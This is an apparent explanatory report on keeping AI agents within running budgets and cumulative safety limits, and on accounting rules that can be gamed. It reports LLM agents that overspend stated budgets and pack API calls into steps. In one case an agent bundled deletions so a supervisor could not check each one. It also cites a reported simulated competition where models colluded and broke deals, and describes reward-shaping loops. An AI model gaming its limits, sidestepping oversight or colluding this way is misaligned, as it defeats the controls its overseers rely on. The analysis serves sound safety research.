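The network computes z, a number between 0 and 1, at every step. If z averages 0.01, only about 5% of an old entry is left after 300 steps. That may not matter for a limit on the last 20 steps, but to track a lifetime total the network must learn to keep z extremely close to zero whenever nothing relevant happens.

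No kind of memory can recover events that the agent never observed. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) explicitly requires the events passed to the reward machine to preserve enough of the history to determine the reward. If a robot's sensors can't distinguish a hot room from the one next door, more labels won't help it count its visits to the hot room.

### Different accounts, same labels

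Consider again the two limits for the hot room:

- **Count:** at most three steps there in the whole run
- **Sliding window:** at most three steps there in any 20 consecutive steps

If training runs last 20 steps, the window always covers the entire run. The two rules therefore give the same label to every possible run and every part of a run, so an agent can't learn from the labels which rule applies, however many it sees.

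If the robot works for 60 steps, the sliding window allows it nine steps in the hot room, three in each block of 20, while the count still allows only three. If the true limit is the count but the robot has learned the window, it can receive three times the permitted exposure. In the opposite case, it stays safe but gives up six permitted steps.

A single run of 21 steps could distinguish the count limit from the window limit. If the robot is in the room at steps 1, 2, 3 and 21, it breaks the count limit but not the window limit. Longer runs help only if they include patterns like this one, and an agent that already avoids a fourth step in the room won't produce them.

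A preference for small machines doesn't solve the problem. It would favor the count here, with 5 states against 1,141. But if the robot made a single unbroken visit to the room in every training run, the rule "never four steps in a row" would also fit all the labels. That rule needs only 5 states too, and it lets the robot return any number of times. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025) also cites earlier work which found that the smallest machine isn't necessarily the best when the agent sees only part of the state.

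The costs can also be ambiguous. Low and colleagues point out that C-T's predictions don't change if one adds the same constant to the limit and to the total cost of every run. Suppose all the training runs last 100 steps and the true limit is 25. A learner could add 0.1 to the cost of every step and raise the limit to 35, and every training run would keep its label. But a run of 50 steps with a true cost of 28 would count as safe, with a total of 33, and any run longer than 350 steps would count as unsafe even if its true cost was zero. Labels partway through a run, like those TraCeS uses, can rule out this mistake.

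Learning from demonstrations leaves even more room for error. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) studies agents that see only safe examples and never the costs. An expert who never spends more than two steps in the hot room could be obeying a limit of two, three or a hundred. *SafeMIL* (2025) adds a small number of runs known to break the limit to a large unlabeled collection, which gives the learner some evidence of what is forbidden.

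TraCeS reduces the problem by collecting new labels as the agent's behavior changes. It requests labels for the runs whose total learned cost is most uncertain. On Hopper, this brought the average cost down to 18, compared with 31 when it chose runs at random. But the uncertainty estimate comes from a single network. If that network had confidently learned the sliding window, its uncertainty would be low on the run that proves it wrong, so TraCeS would not prioritize that run for labeling. The TraCeS tasks also have fixed lengths, so good results on them don't show that the learned limit would hold on longer runs.

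A designer who suspects that several accounts fit could train a model of each and ask people to label the runs on which the models disagree. Without such labels, a cautious designer would allow only what is permitted under every plausible account. This works well for the count and the window, where the robot gets six fewer steps in the room. But if the account with the extra 0.1 per step were also plausible, the robot could never work for more than 350 steps.

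## Do language-model agents keep to a running budget?

Language-model agents often exceed a budget stated in their instructions, even when they can see how much of it is left. Training with a penalty for exceeding the budget helps a lot, but no method in the studies below made an agent comply every time.

In such an agent, a language model works on a task over many turns by writing text, running code or calling other software. A designer can write the limit and the remaining budget directly into the text that the model reads, so the agent doesn't have to infer them from labels. It can still go over for at least three reasons:

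- **Forgetting the rule:** the limit no longer affects what the agent does.
- **Misjudging the total:** the agent is wrong about how much it has spent or how much it still needs.
- **Knowingly overspending:** the agent has the right limit and the right total, and goes over anyway.

A researcher could tell these explanations apart by stopping the agent just before it goes over budget and asking it what the limit is, how much is left and how much the next action will use. None of the studies below does all of this, so each can rule out only some of them.

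### Stating the budget

In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents faulty Python programs to repair, with up to ten attempts each. In one condition, the prompt stated a budget of about 1,500 tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes), but nothing enforced it. These agents used 9,281 tokens on average, about six times the budget, compared with 10,088 for agents given no budget. In 22% of the runs with a stated budget, the agent continued until it reached a hidden safety limit of 40,000 tokens.

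Announcing a budget didn't help either when the researchers enforced it. Agents that were told about the cutoff solved 57.9% of the tasks, compared with 60.7% for agents whose prompt contained an irrelevant sentence of similar length and 53.5% for agents with no extra sentence. A countdown after each turn had no clear effect beyond that of an irrelevant message.

The study used small open models, and its enforced budget allowed only about two attempts, which left little to plan. In the runs without a cutoff, the agents saw the limit but no running total. They may have ignored the limit or lost track of how much they had used, and the experiment doesn't show which.

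### Training with a penalty

Lamb and colleagues trained agents to respond to budgets, using the 4-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of the open model Qwen3.5. Most of the tasks came from AppWorld, a set of simulated apps that the agent operates by writing Python code one block at a time, seeing each result before writing the next block. Each agent learned to manage a budget of either steps (blocks of code), API calls (requests to an app) or generated tokens. Other agents trained on BabyAI, a text-based grid world with a limit on turns.

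Each agent was trained with six different budgets, which ranged from 10 to 29 steps for the larger model. After each turn, it received text stating its total budget and how much was left, which is a form of state augmentation.

A solved task is worth 1 and a failed task 0, and the study compares ten ways of combining this score with the budget. Two of the gradual penalties depend on x, the overrun as a fraction of the budget:

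straight line: ½ × the smaller of x and 1

curve: 2 / (1 + e^(−2x)) − 1

The method also penalizes overspending with the learned weights described earlier, one for each budget, which here permit the agent to overspend in 5% of runs.

The table shows what six of the rules give for a run that takes 30 steps with a budget of 20, so that x is 0.5, when the learned prices are at their caps. All six rules give 1 for a task solved within budget and 0 for a failure within budget. The last column is based on the percentage of tasks solved within budget. It shows how many percentage points each rule fell below the best rule at each budget, averaged over eight experiments.

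| Rule for going over | Solved in 30 steps | Failed in 30 steps | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of zero | 0 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Score of minus one | −1 | −1 | 6.0 |
| Straight-line penalty | 0.75 | −0.25 | 14.0 |
| Curved penalty | 0.54 | −0.46 | 3.8 |
| Learned price | 0 | −1 | 7.5 |
| Learned price plus straight line | 0.25 | −0.75 | 2.9 |

Before this training, with 36 steps allowed, the larger model solved 37% of tasks within budget and the smaller one 19%. The larger model kept to its token budget in fewer than half of its runs. Both models could read the limit and the remaining budget after every turn, so forgetting the limit or miscounting is unlikely to be the main reason for these results. Training on task success alone improved the results, but the agents still often went over budget because their reward didn't depend on it. With the better budget penalties, agents solved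 more tasks within budget and went over it less often.

These two goals conflict, as the first two rules show. Suppose an agent near its limit can give up or make one more attempt, which solves the task within budget with probability p and otherwise puts it over budget. Success scores 1 and giving up scores 0. If overspending also scores 0, trying scores p on average, so the agent should always try. If overspending scores −1, trying scores p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, so the agent should try only if p is above ½. Agents trained with the harsher rule generally kept to the budget best, but they solved fewer tasks within it.

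It's less clear why some of the other rules did badly. The straight-line penalty is very lenient, deducting only 0.05 when an agent goes 10% over budget, but the curved penalty deducts only about 0.10 for the same overrun and did far better. The learned price has a different weakness. Training compares eight attempts at the same task with the same budget and reinforces those that score above average. If all eight fail and go over budget, the learned price gives them the same score, so the agent learns nothing from them. Adding the straight-line penalty fixes this, because the attempts that overspend least then score highest. But this weakness may not fully explain the learned price's poor result, since the rule that scores every overrun zero has it too and came second of the ten.

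The learned penalty weight may also have taken effect too late. It starts at zero, and for the larger model each update raises it by at most 0.06 times the amount by which the share of overspending runs exceeds the permitted 5%. If an agent overspent in 25% of its runs, the weight would take more than 80 of the 120 training updates to reach its cap.

Stopping every training run at the limit led to an average shortfall of 7.6 points, compared with 3.3 when runs could continue past the limit but scored zero. This is probably because an agent that is always stopped at the limit never experiences the consequences of overspending, while letting runs continue allows training to reinforce attempts that finish within budget over those that don't. A score of zero gives the agent no reason to stop once it is over budget, a weakness that recurs with other accounts, but the overruns under this rule were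 fairly small.

Most of these results come from a single training run per rule. When Lamb and colleagues repeated the training for two of the rules, the three agents with the straight-line penalty differed by about ten points at medium budgets. The gap between 2.9 and 3.3 therefore means little, while the gap between 3 and 14 is probably real.

The trained agents adapted to AppWorld budgets they hadn't practised with, and to harder AppWorld tasks with unfamiliar apps. Without further training, they also did better than the untrained models on ASTRA, a collection of personal-assistant tasks involving email, calendars and contacts. However, the researchers had given ASTRA the same Python interface as AppWorld, so the agents could work on the new tasks in a familiar way.

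No rule produced perfect compliance across all the budgets and tasks, and even a cutoff can act too late. *Token Budgets* (2026), a catalogue of 63 cases in which agents overran their budgets, describes a gateway that counts the cost of a call only after the call returns. It then blocks the next call, but the last one may already have exceeded the limit. It is safer to reserve the estimated cost before making the call, and a program that did this stayed within its budget in all 90 test runs.

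### More calls in each step

Lamb and colleagues trained agents with step budgets, and the agents learned to combine API calls in one block of code. Agents trained with three of the better rules made about 1.9 calls per step when allowed 10 steps and 1.5 to 1.6 when allowed 32. An agent trained on success alone made about one call per step whatever its budget.

The idea of batching came from the prompt, which told all the agents that a whole block counts as one step and that they should batch independent calls. Only the agents with a budget penalty learned to follow this advice more closely. Some of the difference between budgets may also arise because the averages cover only runs that finished within budget. With 10 steps allowed, runs with more batching were more likely to finish in time.

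Whether batching is good depends on why the designer limits steps. Each step requires another call to the language model, which takes time and money. If the limit is meant to reduce those calls, an agent that does the same work in fewer steps is doing what the designer wanted.

But a designer might count steps because they are easy to count, when the real concern is the load on the apps. Ten steps with 1.9 calls each put nearly twice as much load on the apps as ten steps with one call each, yet the account records 10 in both cases. An agent that packs more calls into each step is then gaming the account, like the client that bundles its requests to stay under a rate limit. A step limit can also stand in for oversight, if somebody checks the result of each step before the next. In one training run, the agent had two steps left and decided to combine several delete operations in a single block,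 which would have kept a supervisor from checking each deletion before the next.

Batching can also leave the agent with less information. In BabyAI, the agent can make several moves in one turn, but it sees nothing new until all of them are finished. In one run with a budget of seven turns, the agent sent seven moves at once and finished in four turns. This works well when the route is clear, but a wrong first move could waste the other six.

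The agents with API-call budgets couldn't save any calls this way, since each call counts separately. They made many more calls on harder tasks, but the number changed little with the size of the budget.

### Forgetting the rule

A budget stated once at the start of a long task may gradually lose its effect. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, tested for this with simpler rules that involve no running total. At the second turn of a conversation about a software fault, the model read a file with eight formatting rules. Three were requirements, such as including an incident number in every response, and five were prohibitions, such as never using bullet points. Between turns 5 and 25, the user asked for a long report on the incident, and a program checked it against the rules.

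Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of reports at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25, but it included the required incident number every time. Gamage concludes that models obey prohibitions less often as a conversation goes on but keep following requirements. Gamage suggests this is because following a requirement adds an example to the conversation that the model can copy later, which obeying a prohibition does not.

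Most of the decline came from one rule, the ban on bullet points. Bullet points suit incident reports, and a model that used them once might copy its own earlier formatting. Mistral's compliance with a ban on code blocks also fell, from 100% to 53%, but the model obeyed bans on first-person pronouns and the word "however" in at least 90% of reports throughout. Another model, Qwen 3.5, ended fewer than half of its reports with the required phrase at every depth. A fourth model, Gemma 4, broke almost no rules in 363 trials.

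These rules involve no running total that a model could misjudge, so the experiment comes closer than the others to isolating forgetting. But the models were not asked to state the rules when they broke them, so they may still have been able to. Gamage recommends restating prohibitions every seven to ten turns for the two models whose compliance declined most. The budget message that Lamb and colleagues' agents received each turn similarly restated the limit along with the updated total.

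### Misjudging the total

To stay within a budget, an agent must estimate how much more it will use to finish the task. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, could do this. They recorded each model working without a budget, then replayed the run up to each turn and told the model how much it had used so far. The model had to give a range for how much more it would need or declare the task impossible. The tasks were solving box-pushing puzzles, answering questions that required several searches, repairing software and managing a simulated warehouse.

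In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. On software repairs, their predicted ranges contained the true remaining cost in only 6.5% to 44% of cases. In runs that eventually failed, they still judged the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Models that were better at a task were not much better at estimating its cost (the correlation was only about 0.35).

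Even with these poor estimates, stopping each run as soon as the model labeled the task impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, while lowering the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Lin and colleagues also trained a small model on the puzzles. Its accuracy at predicting whether a task was feasible rose from 25.5% to about 90%, but the cost ranges it predicted still missed the true cost more than half the time.

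BAGEN isolates errors in predicting future spending, because the models had access to what they had already spent and had no limit to obey while working. It can't show whether a model would lose track of a limit or exceed one it was still tracking.

*Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent had to process millions of similar items, such as search queries paired with products, with a budget of 5 million tokens. That was far too few to run the language model on every item, so the agent had to use part of its budget to build something that used fewer tokens, such as a small classifier. It could check its remaining tokens and time at any point.

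A program stopped any run that used up its budget. In 31 of 60 runs, the agent did worse than the better of two small models the researchers had trained by a fixed procedure with the same token budget. On the task of detecting AI-written text, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score was 0.500, the same score as handing in nothing. Poor budgeting could explain such results, but so could a badly built classifier. The cutoff also kept agents from continuing past the budget, so the experiment can't show whether they would respect a limit that nobody enforced.

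*CostBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could find the cheapest way to complete travel-planning tasks using tools with different prices, with no spending limit. On the hardest tasks, GPT-5 matched the cheapest plan less than 75% of the time. Results got worse when tools failed or prices changed during a task.

### Overspending with the total in view

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2026) tested two small, older models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on simple tasks that lasted 100 steps. In one task, the model divides up to 10 units per step between two running totals. Each unit brings less reward as its total grows, and the model loses reward when the totals become unbalanced. The penalty for imbalance therefore depends on the model's past choices.

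In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku started with fairly even splits, but from step 11 it put all 10 units into the first total at every step. By the end, that total was 1,076 and the other was 154. By the paper's formulas, the last step earned about 0.9 for the 10 units and lost 460 for the imbalance.

In another task, the models had to keep two levels near a target of 100. In one run, GPT-4o mini did this well for about 40 steps, then kept adding to one level until that level was more than 200 above the target. Both models could usually manage a single level. In the task with two totals, a hint about the need for balance helped, but some runs still failed.

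The rules stayed in the prompt throughout, and the models received the current totals and penalties at every step, so they are unlikely to have failed because they misjudged a total. But "knowingly" may be too strong a word, because Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have been repeating their own recent actions. They ran each task ten times per model and give examples of failures instead of failure rates, so it is unclear how common the drift is. Newer models may not show it.

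Simulated businesses provide a longer test with a running account. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes one in which an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year and is scored on its final bank balance. In August 2026, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* reported that Claude Opus 5 finished with an average of $11,182 in a version with competing machines. But a final balance is weak evidence that an agent kept to a limit, because an agent that nearly ran out of money during the year can finish with as much as one that was always careful.

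*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) also examined what the agents wrote as they worked. Each agent runs a simulated startup for a year, starting with \$200,000 and a payroll that grows as it completes contracts. The startup goes bankrupt if its balance ever falls below zero. This is an anytime constraint with refunds, because income raises the balance again. At every turn the agent sees its balance, its payroll and an estimate of how long the money will last. It can read only the last 20 turns of the conversation and any notes it has kept. Seven of the 12 models tested finished below \$200,000 on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 averaged \$1.27 million.

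Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.20 each went bankrupt in two of three runs, and their notes suggest different problems. Sonnet wrote itself a rule to take one contract at a time, although the instructions told agents to run several at once when possible. It then accepted four on the next turn. Its notes still listed a balance of \$152,000 when the real figure was −\$3,000, which looks like a misjudged total, although it was shown the correct balance every turn.

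Grok comes closest to knowingly overspending. It correctly predicted that its money would last only another month, but with six days left it accepted a contract from a client whose earlier contracts had all failed. He et al. call this pattern "aware inaction". But a company six days from bankruptcy has little to lose from one more bad contract, so even this may have been a gamble to survive rather than disregard for the limit.

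## Which accounting rules can be gamed, and how can they be repaired?

An agent can lower its penalty without doing less harm if the penalty depends on how it divides up its actions, when it takes them or whether anyone records them. Basing the penalty on the running total removes the gains from dividing and timing actions, but it requires a longer memory and doesn't help if the record is wrong.

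### Splitting and bundling

Suppose a regulator fines factories \$1,000 for every spill above 100 liters. A factory with 300 liters of waste can release it in three spills of 100 liters and pay no fine, while the river receives the same 300 liters.

Let f(x) be the penalty for an action of size x, computed without any record of past actions. Splitting an action into parts x and y lowers the total penalty if f(x) + f(y) is less than f(x + y), and bundling two actions lowers it if the sum is greater. To rule out both, f(x) + f(y) must equal f(x + y) for all x and y. If the penalty is never negative, this requires f(x) = c × x, a flat rate per unit. Any other non-negative penalty that depends only on the current action therefore rewards splitting or bundling at some sizes. A fixed penalty per request, whatever its size, rewards bundling, which is why agents with step budgets packed more API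 calls into each step.

Bank customers split cash transactions for a similar reason. American banks must report cash transactions above \$10,000 to the government, and people who want to avoid the report make several smaller transactions instead, a practice called *structuring*. Dennis Hastert, a former Speaker of the House of Representatives, withdrew \$50,000 at a time to pay for someone's silence until his bank asked about the withdrawals. He then took out less than \$10,000 at a time, for a total of \$952,000, and pleaded guilty to structuring in 2015.

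The obvious repair is to add the pieces together. Banks must combine a customer's cash deposits on the same day, so three deposits of \$4,000 lead to a report. But the total resets each day, so a customer can deposit \$9,000 a day for ten days without triggering one. In 1986 Congress therefore made it a crime to split transactions to avoid the report, even if the money is legal. This rule depends on intent, which is hard to tell from deposit records. A restaurant that banks its takings every day may also make many deposits just under \$10,000, and the IRS has seized money from such businesses without accusing them of any other crime.

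### Timing

The same calculation applies to penalties per period, with x as the amount of activity in one period. Moving a small amount from a period with x to one with y changes the agent's total penalty by that amount times f′(y) − f′(x), the difference between the marginal rates. If the marginal rate rises with the amount, the agent reduces its total penalty by moving activity into the less busy period until both periods have equal amounts. If the rate falls, the agent reduces its total penalty by moving all activity into the busier period.

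For example, take an income of 100 over two years:

| Tax rate in each year | 50 each year | 100 in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 40% up to 50, then 10% | 20 + 20 = 40 | 20 + 5 = 25 |
| 10% up to 50, then 40% | 5 + 5 = 10 | 5 + 20 = 25 |

In *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020), simulated workers learned to lower their taxes by shifting income between tax periods. American households do something similar by shifting deductible expenses between years, because each year they may deduct either a standard amount or their actual expenses. Suppose the standard amount is \$15,000 and a household has deductible expenses of \$10,000 a year. If it pays them as they arise, it deducts the standard amount in both years, for a total of \$30,000. If it pays both years' expenses in one year, it deducts \$20,000 that year and \$15,000 in the other, for a total of \$35,000. Financial advisers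 openly recommend this and call it "bunching".

Responding to such a penalty isn't always gaming. If a power grid fails only when demand peaks, an hourly rate that rises with use lowers the risk of failure, as intended, by making customers spread out their use. Spreading actions out over time is gaming if the harm depends on their total and the agent does so without reducing that total.

### Window boundaries

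A client can get around a limit on each period by acting just before and just after it resets. Appwrite, a software company, gives the example of a limit of 100 requests a minute. A client can send 100 in the last second of one minute and 100 in the first second of the next, and the server accepts all 200. Appwrite adds that the limit resets for all clients at the same moment, so those that were waiting tend to send their requests together just afterwards.

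Fixed five-year dose periods have the same weakness. A worker who receives nothing for three years can take 50 mSv in each of the last two years of one period and the first two years of the next. The total is 200 mSv in four years, or 50 a year instead of the intended average of 20. The European rule covers any five consecutive years, so it allows at most 100 mSv over the same four years, but the employer has to record each year's dose separately.

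The boundary probably matters much less for the worker than for the server. Over the ten years, the worker has received 200 mSv, the same as a colleague who received 20 mSv every year. Dose limits are based on the assumption that cancer risk grows with total dose. If so, the two face about the same risk. But a server that can handle 100 requests at once may fail when it gets 200.

A sliding window closes the gap completely, but the server must remember the time of every recent request. Desgats, in *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains*, describes a cheaper approximation at Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for websites. The server keeps only two counts, one for the current minute and one for the previous minute. It assumes that the earlier requests were evenly spread and counts the share that would fall within the last 60 seconds. With 42 requests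 in the previous minute and 18 in the first 15 seconds of this one, the estimate is

42 × 45/60 + 18 = 49.5

which is just within a limit of 50. In a test on 400 million requests, the server wrongly accepted or refused only 0.003% of them.

That figure is a poor guide to what a client could do on purpose. Suppose the limit is 100 requests per minute, and a client sends 100 at the very end of one minute. Near the end of the next minute, the server counts almost none of them and accepts nearly 100 more, although fewer than 60 seconds have passed. The approximation prevents a sudden burst of twice the limit, but a client can still exceed the limit within a 60-second period.

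Neither does a token bucket that holds 100 tokens and refills at 100 a minute. A client can use the full bucket and then each new token as it arrives:

| Rule | Most requests in 2 seconds | Most requests in a minute | What the server stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window | 200 | 200 | one count |
| Two counts | about 103 | almost 200 | two counts |
| Token bucket | about 103 | 200 | tokens, time of last update |
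| Sliding window | 100 | 100 | up to 100 times |

A smaller bucket, such as one that holds 10 tokens and refills at 90 a minute, can guarantee at most 100 requests in any minute. But it refuses a harmless burst of 20 from a client that has been silent for an hour, and it lowers the long-run rate by a tenth. Anthropic's *Rate limits*, which covers access to the Claude models, warns customers that such refusals can happen because the company may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one a second. Desgats also objects that customers find it hard to choose both the bucket's size and its refill rate.

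The experience of Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues the certificates websites need for secure connections, suggests that an exact count of past actions is often not worth the trouble. Frank (2025), in *Scaling Our Rate Limits to Prepare for a Billion Active Certificates*, explains that its servers used to count matching entries in a database, mostly over the past week. This strained the database and frustrated customers, who could use up a week's allowance within moments by repeating a faulty request and then had to wait for days.

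The engineers replaced the counts with a rule that refills continuously and stores a single time, T, at which the next request would be due at a steady pace. If I is the normal gap between requests and τ is how early a request may come, the rule for a request at time t is

accept if t ≥ T − τ, then set T to I plus the larger of t and T

With I = 1 second and τ = 2 seconds, a new client can send three requests at once and then one every second. The new system, which also moved the records to faster storage, reduced operations on the old database by 80%.

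### Charging for the total

A designer can remove the gains from splitting and timing by making the bill depend only on the total, like the bridge toll that rises with every crossing. If F(m) is the bill for a total of m, the charges for a whole series of actions add up to

[F(m₁) − F(m₀)] + [F(m₂) − F(m₁)] + … + [F(M) − F(mₙ₋₁)] = F(M) − F(m₀)

Each intermediate term is added once and subtracted once, so the sum "telescopes", leaving only the first and last terms. The agent gets the same penalty however it divides the total and in whatever order it acts. If the regulator bases its fine on the total the factory spills over the whole year, three spills of 100 liters draw the same fine as one of 300.

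Let F, the tax on cumulative income, be 40% of the first 50 and 10% of the rest. Someone who earns 50 in each of two years now pays 20 and then 5, for the same total of 25 as someone who earns 100 in one year. In 1939, the economist William Vickrey proposed taxing people on their cumulative income, mainly so that those with uneven incomes would not pay more than others.

The person can still gain by paying later. At 5% interest, a tax of 25 paid in the first year is worth 26.25 a year later, so it's better to earn the income in the second year. Vickrey's plan deals with this by crediting earlier payments with interest. The payment in each year is

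F(new total) − 1.05 × F(old total)

Someone who earns 50 in each year pays 20 in the first year and 25 − 21 = 4 in the second. Someone who earns everything in the first year pays 25 that year and gets 1.25 back in the second. At the end of the second year, both series of payments are worth 25, which is what someone who earned everything in the second year pays.

The authority must keep the record for as long as the total runs, which for income could mean a whole working life. If it resets the total earlier to save effort, it creates a new boundary that people can exploit. An agent can also start again from zero if it can open a second account under another name.

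Charging for the total does not prevent harm that comes from peaks. If a server charges by the month's total, a client pays the same whether it spreads its requests over the month or sends them all in one second. An operator who also wants to prevent overload needs a short-term limit, which has the boundary problems described above.

### Credits for undoing harm

If an agent earns credit for reducing harm, it may create harm so that it can reduce it. Under a United Nations program, chemical factories earned carbon credits by destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that is a byproduct of making a refrigerant. The credits were worth far more than it cost to destroy the gas, and some factories produced more of it just to destroy it. The European Union stopped accepting these credits in 2013.

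If the penalty for creating a unit of harm is p and the reward for removing it is c, an agent that does both earns c − p, minus the cost of the work. The program had set p at zero. If p equals c, the agent earns nothing, no matter how often it repeats the cycle.

The same problem arises in *reward shaping*, where engineers give a learning agent extra rewards to guide it toward a goal. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* gives an example in which each step loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. The designer adds 3 points for every step in the right direction. One step forward and one step back then earns 3 − 2 = 1 point, so an agent that goes back and forth long enough earns more than one that reaches the goal. If each step back also takes away the 3 added points, the round trip loses 2 points.

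Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the general form of this repair. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called a *potential*, to every state, such as minus the distance to the goal. Moving from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Over a run from s₀ to s_T, the extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

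This is again a telescoping sum. If the potential is zero wherever a run can end, only −Φ(s₀) is left. (In a task that never ends, the last term shrinks to zero as long as the potential is bounded.) The extra rewards therefore change the total of every policy that starts in s₀ by the same amount, so optimal and near-optimal policies remain so.

With discounting, a loop can bring in a little extra reward. Suppose Φ(s) = −10, γ = 0.99 and an agent returns to s after six steps. The loop earns (0.99⁶ − 1) × (−10), or about 0.59. But it also delays the reward of 10 for finishing by six steps, which lowers the discounted value of that reward to about 9.41. The agent gets 10 in total with or without the loop. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) notes that the theorem allows positive rewards around a loop but rules out a net gain from looping.

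Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other extra reward for moving between states, apart from a rescaling of the original reward, can change the best policy in some MDP. A designer who knows more about a particular task may still find another form that is safe there. For example, an agent can't repeatedly collect a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone, although *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that the bonus can still change which route the agent prefers. The state must also record which bonuses the agent has already received.

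*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the potential has to be zero at the end of a run because there is no later step at which to subtract it. Otherwise an agent could gain by ending the run in a state with a high potential.

The theorem guarantees that shaping won't change the best policy, but a penalty is supposed to change it. If Φ is minus the penalty for the harm so far, −F(m), and starts at zero, then creating harm lowers the agent's reward and removing it reverses the loss. But if Φ returns to zero at the end, the last step cancels the whole penalty, even if the agent never removed the harm. To deter harm, the designer has to leave out that final cancellation, so that the agent's total penalty is γᵀF(M). This amounts to penalizing the total, and going around a loop still doesn't reduce the penalty unless the loop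 also delays the end of the run.

Even when a potential leaves the best policy unchanged, it can make an agent behave worse while it is learning. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents to cross a grid with a strip of lava that ended the episode if they entered it. The potential was minus the straight-line distance to the goal, divided by the starting distance. Halfway to the goal, stepping into the lava earned about 0.5 because the potential jumped to zero, while the best step toward the goal earned about 0.12. Agents with a wide view died in 53% of episodes early in training, compared with 23% without shaping. A bonus for progress with no penalty for retreat did much worse, and none of the 20 agents trained with it learned its task.

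### Wash sales

Investors can also undo and redo an action for a tax advantage. Suppose an investor buys 100 shares at \$50, the price falls to \$30, and she sells them and immediately buys them back. She still has 100 shares but can now report a loss of \$2,000. If the tax rate is 20% and she has other gains to set the loss against, this saves her \$400.

The investor later gives most of this back in tax. The new shares have a basis of \$30 each, so selling them at \$50 produces a taxable gain of \$2,000 and a tax of \$400. An investor who had held the original shares would have had no gain or loss. The \$30 price cancels when the reported loss and gain are added, so the total here is also zero, and the investor has only delayed the tax. At 5% interest, a delay of ten years is worth about \$154.

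The US *wash-sale rule* removes this advantage. If an investor sells shares at a loss and buys "substantially identical" ones within 30 days before or after the sale, the investor can't deduct the loss yet. Instead, the loss is added to the basis of the new shares, which becomes \$3,000 + \$2,000 = \$5,000, so the shares are taxed as if the sale had never happened.

The rule makes the account harder to keep, because the tax on a sale now depends on purchases up to 30 days later and the investor can't be sure of it on the day of the sale. The rule also applies to people who sold because they no longer wanted the investment and then changed their minds. Investors who want the tax advantage can still get it by waiting 31 days to buy back, at the risk that the price will rise in the meantime, or by buying a similar fund that isn't "substantially identical".

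Taxing the change in the shares' market value every year would remove the reason for such sales, because selling would no longer affect the tax bill. But people would owe tax on gains they hadn't yet received in cash, and somebody would have to value assets that rarely trade.

### Beyond the limit

A fixed penalty for crossing a limit gives an agent no reason to stop once it has crossed. Suppose the limit is 10 units, the penalty for exceeding it is 50, and each unit brings the agent a benefit of 5. Going to 15 units brings an extra benefit of 25, which isn't worth the penalty. Going to 30 brings an extra 100, which is. The penalty therefore deters small violations and permits large ones. In general, if the agent can go as far as M units, crossing a limit L pays when

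benefit per unit × (M − L) > fixed penalty

and the agent then goes all the way to M.

Montesquieu made this argument about criminal law in 1748. He wrote that robbers in Russia always murdered their victims because the punishment was the same whether or not they killed. Robbers in China did not, he wrote, because the punishments differed. His evidence about both countries was thin, but his reasoning applies to any robber who expects that killing the victim will make capture less likely.

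The repair is to penalize each unit beyond the limit. In this example, if the penalty is more than 5 per unit, the agent loses more than it gains from any violation. The designer has to know roughly how much the agent gains from each unit. Very small violations also bring very small penalties, but adding a fixed penalty avoids this. The per-unit penalty stops deterring an agent that has nothing left to lose, like the simulated company that was days from bankruptcy.

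Lost deterrence is a problem only if the agent gains something by continuing. Lamb and colleagues trained agents with a fixed score for any overrun, so an agent that was already over budget could no longer earn anything by solving the task. This may be why the overruns were small. They might have been larger if the user had still valued a late solution and the score had reflected that.

### Harm that nobody records

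All of these repairs work only if the account records the harm correctly. But the larger the penalty for each recorded unit of harm, the more the agent gains by keeping that unit off the record.

Many car insurers give a discount to drivers who make no claims. Suppose the full premium is \$1,000 a year, the discount grows by 10 percentage points a year up to 50%, and a claim lowers it by 20 points. A driver with the full discount pays \$500. After a claim, the premium is \$700 the next year and \$600 the year after, before it returns to \$500. The claim costs the driver \$300, so it's cheaper to pay for damage under \$300 without telling the insurer. Actuaries call this behavior "hunger for bonus".

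The insurer may not mind, since it saves the cost of small claims. But its record makes some drivers look safer than they are. It could improve the record by promising that claims below \$300 won't affect the discount, but it would then have many more small claims to pay. A device in the car that detects collisions would also improve the record, but would give the driver less privacy.

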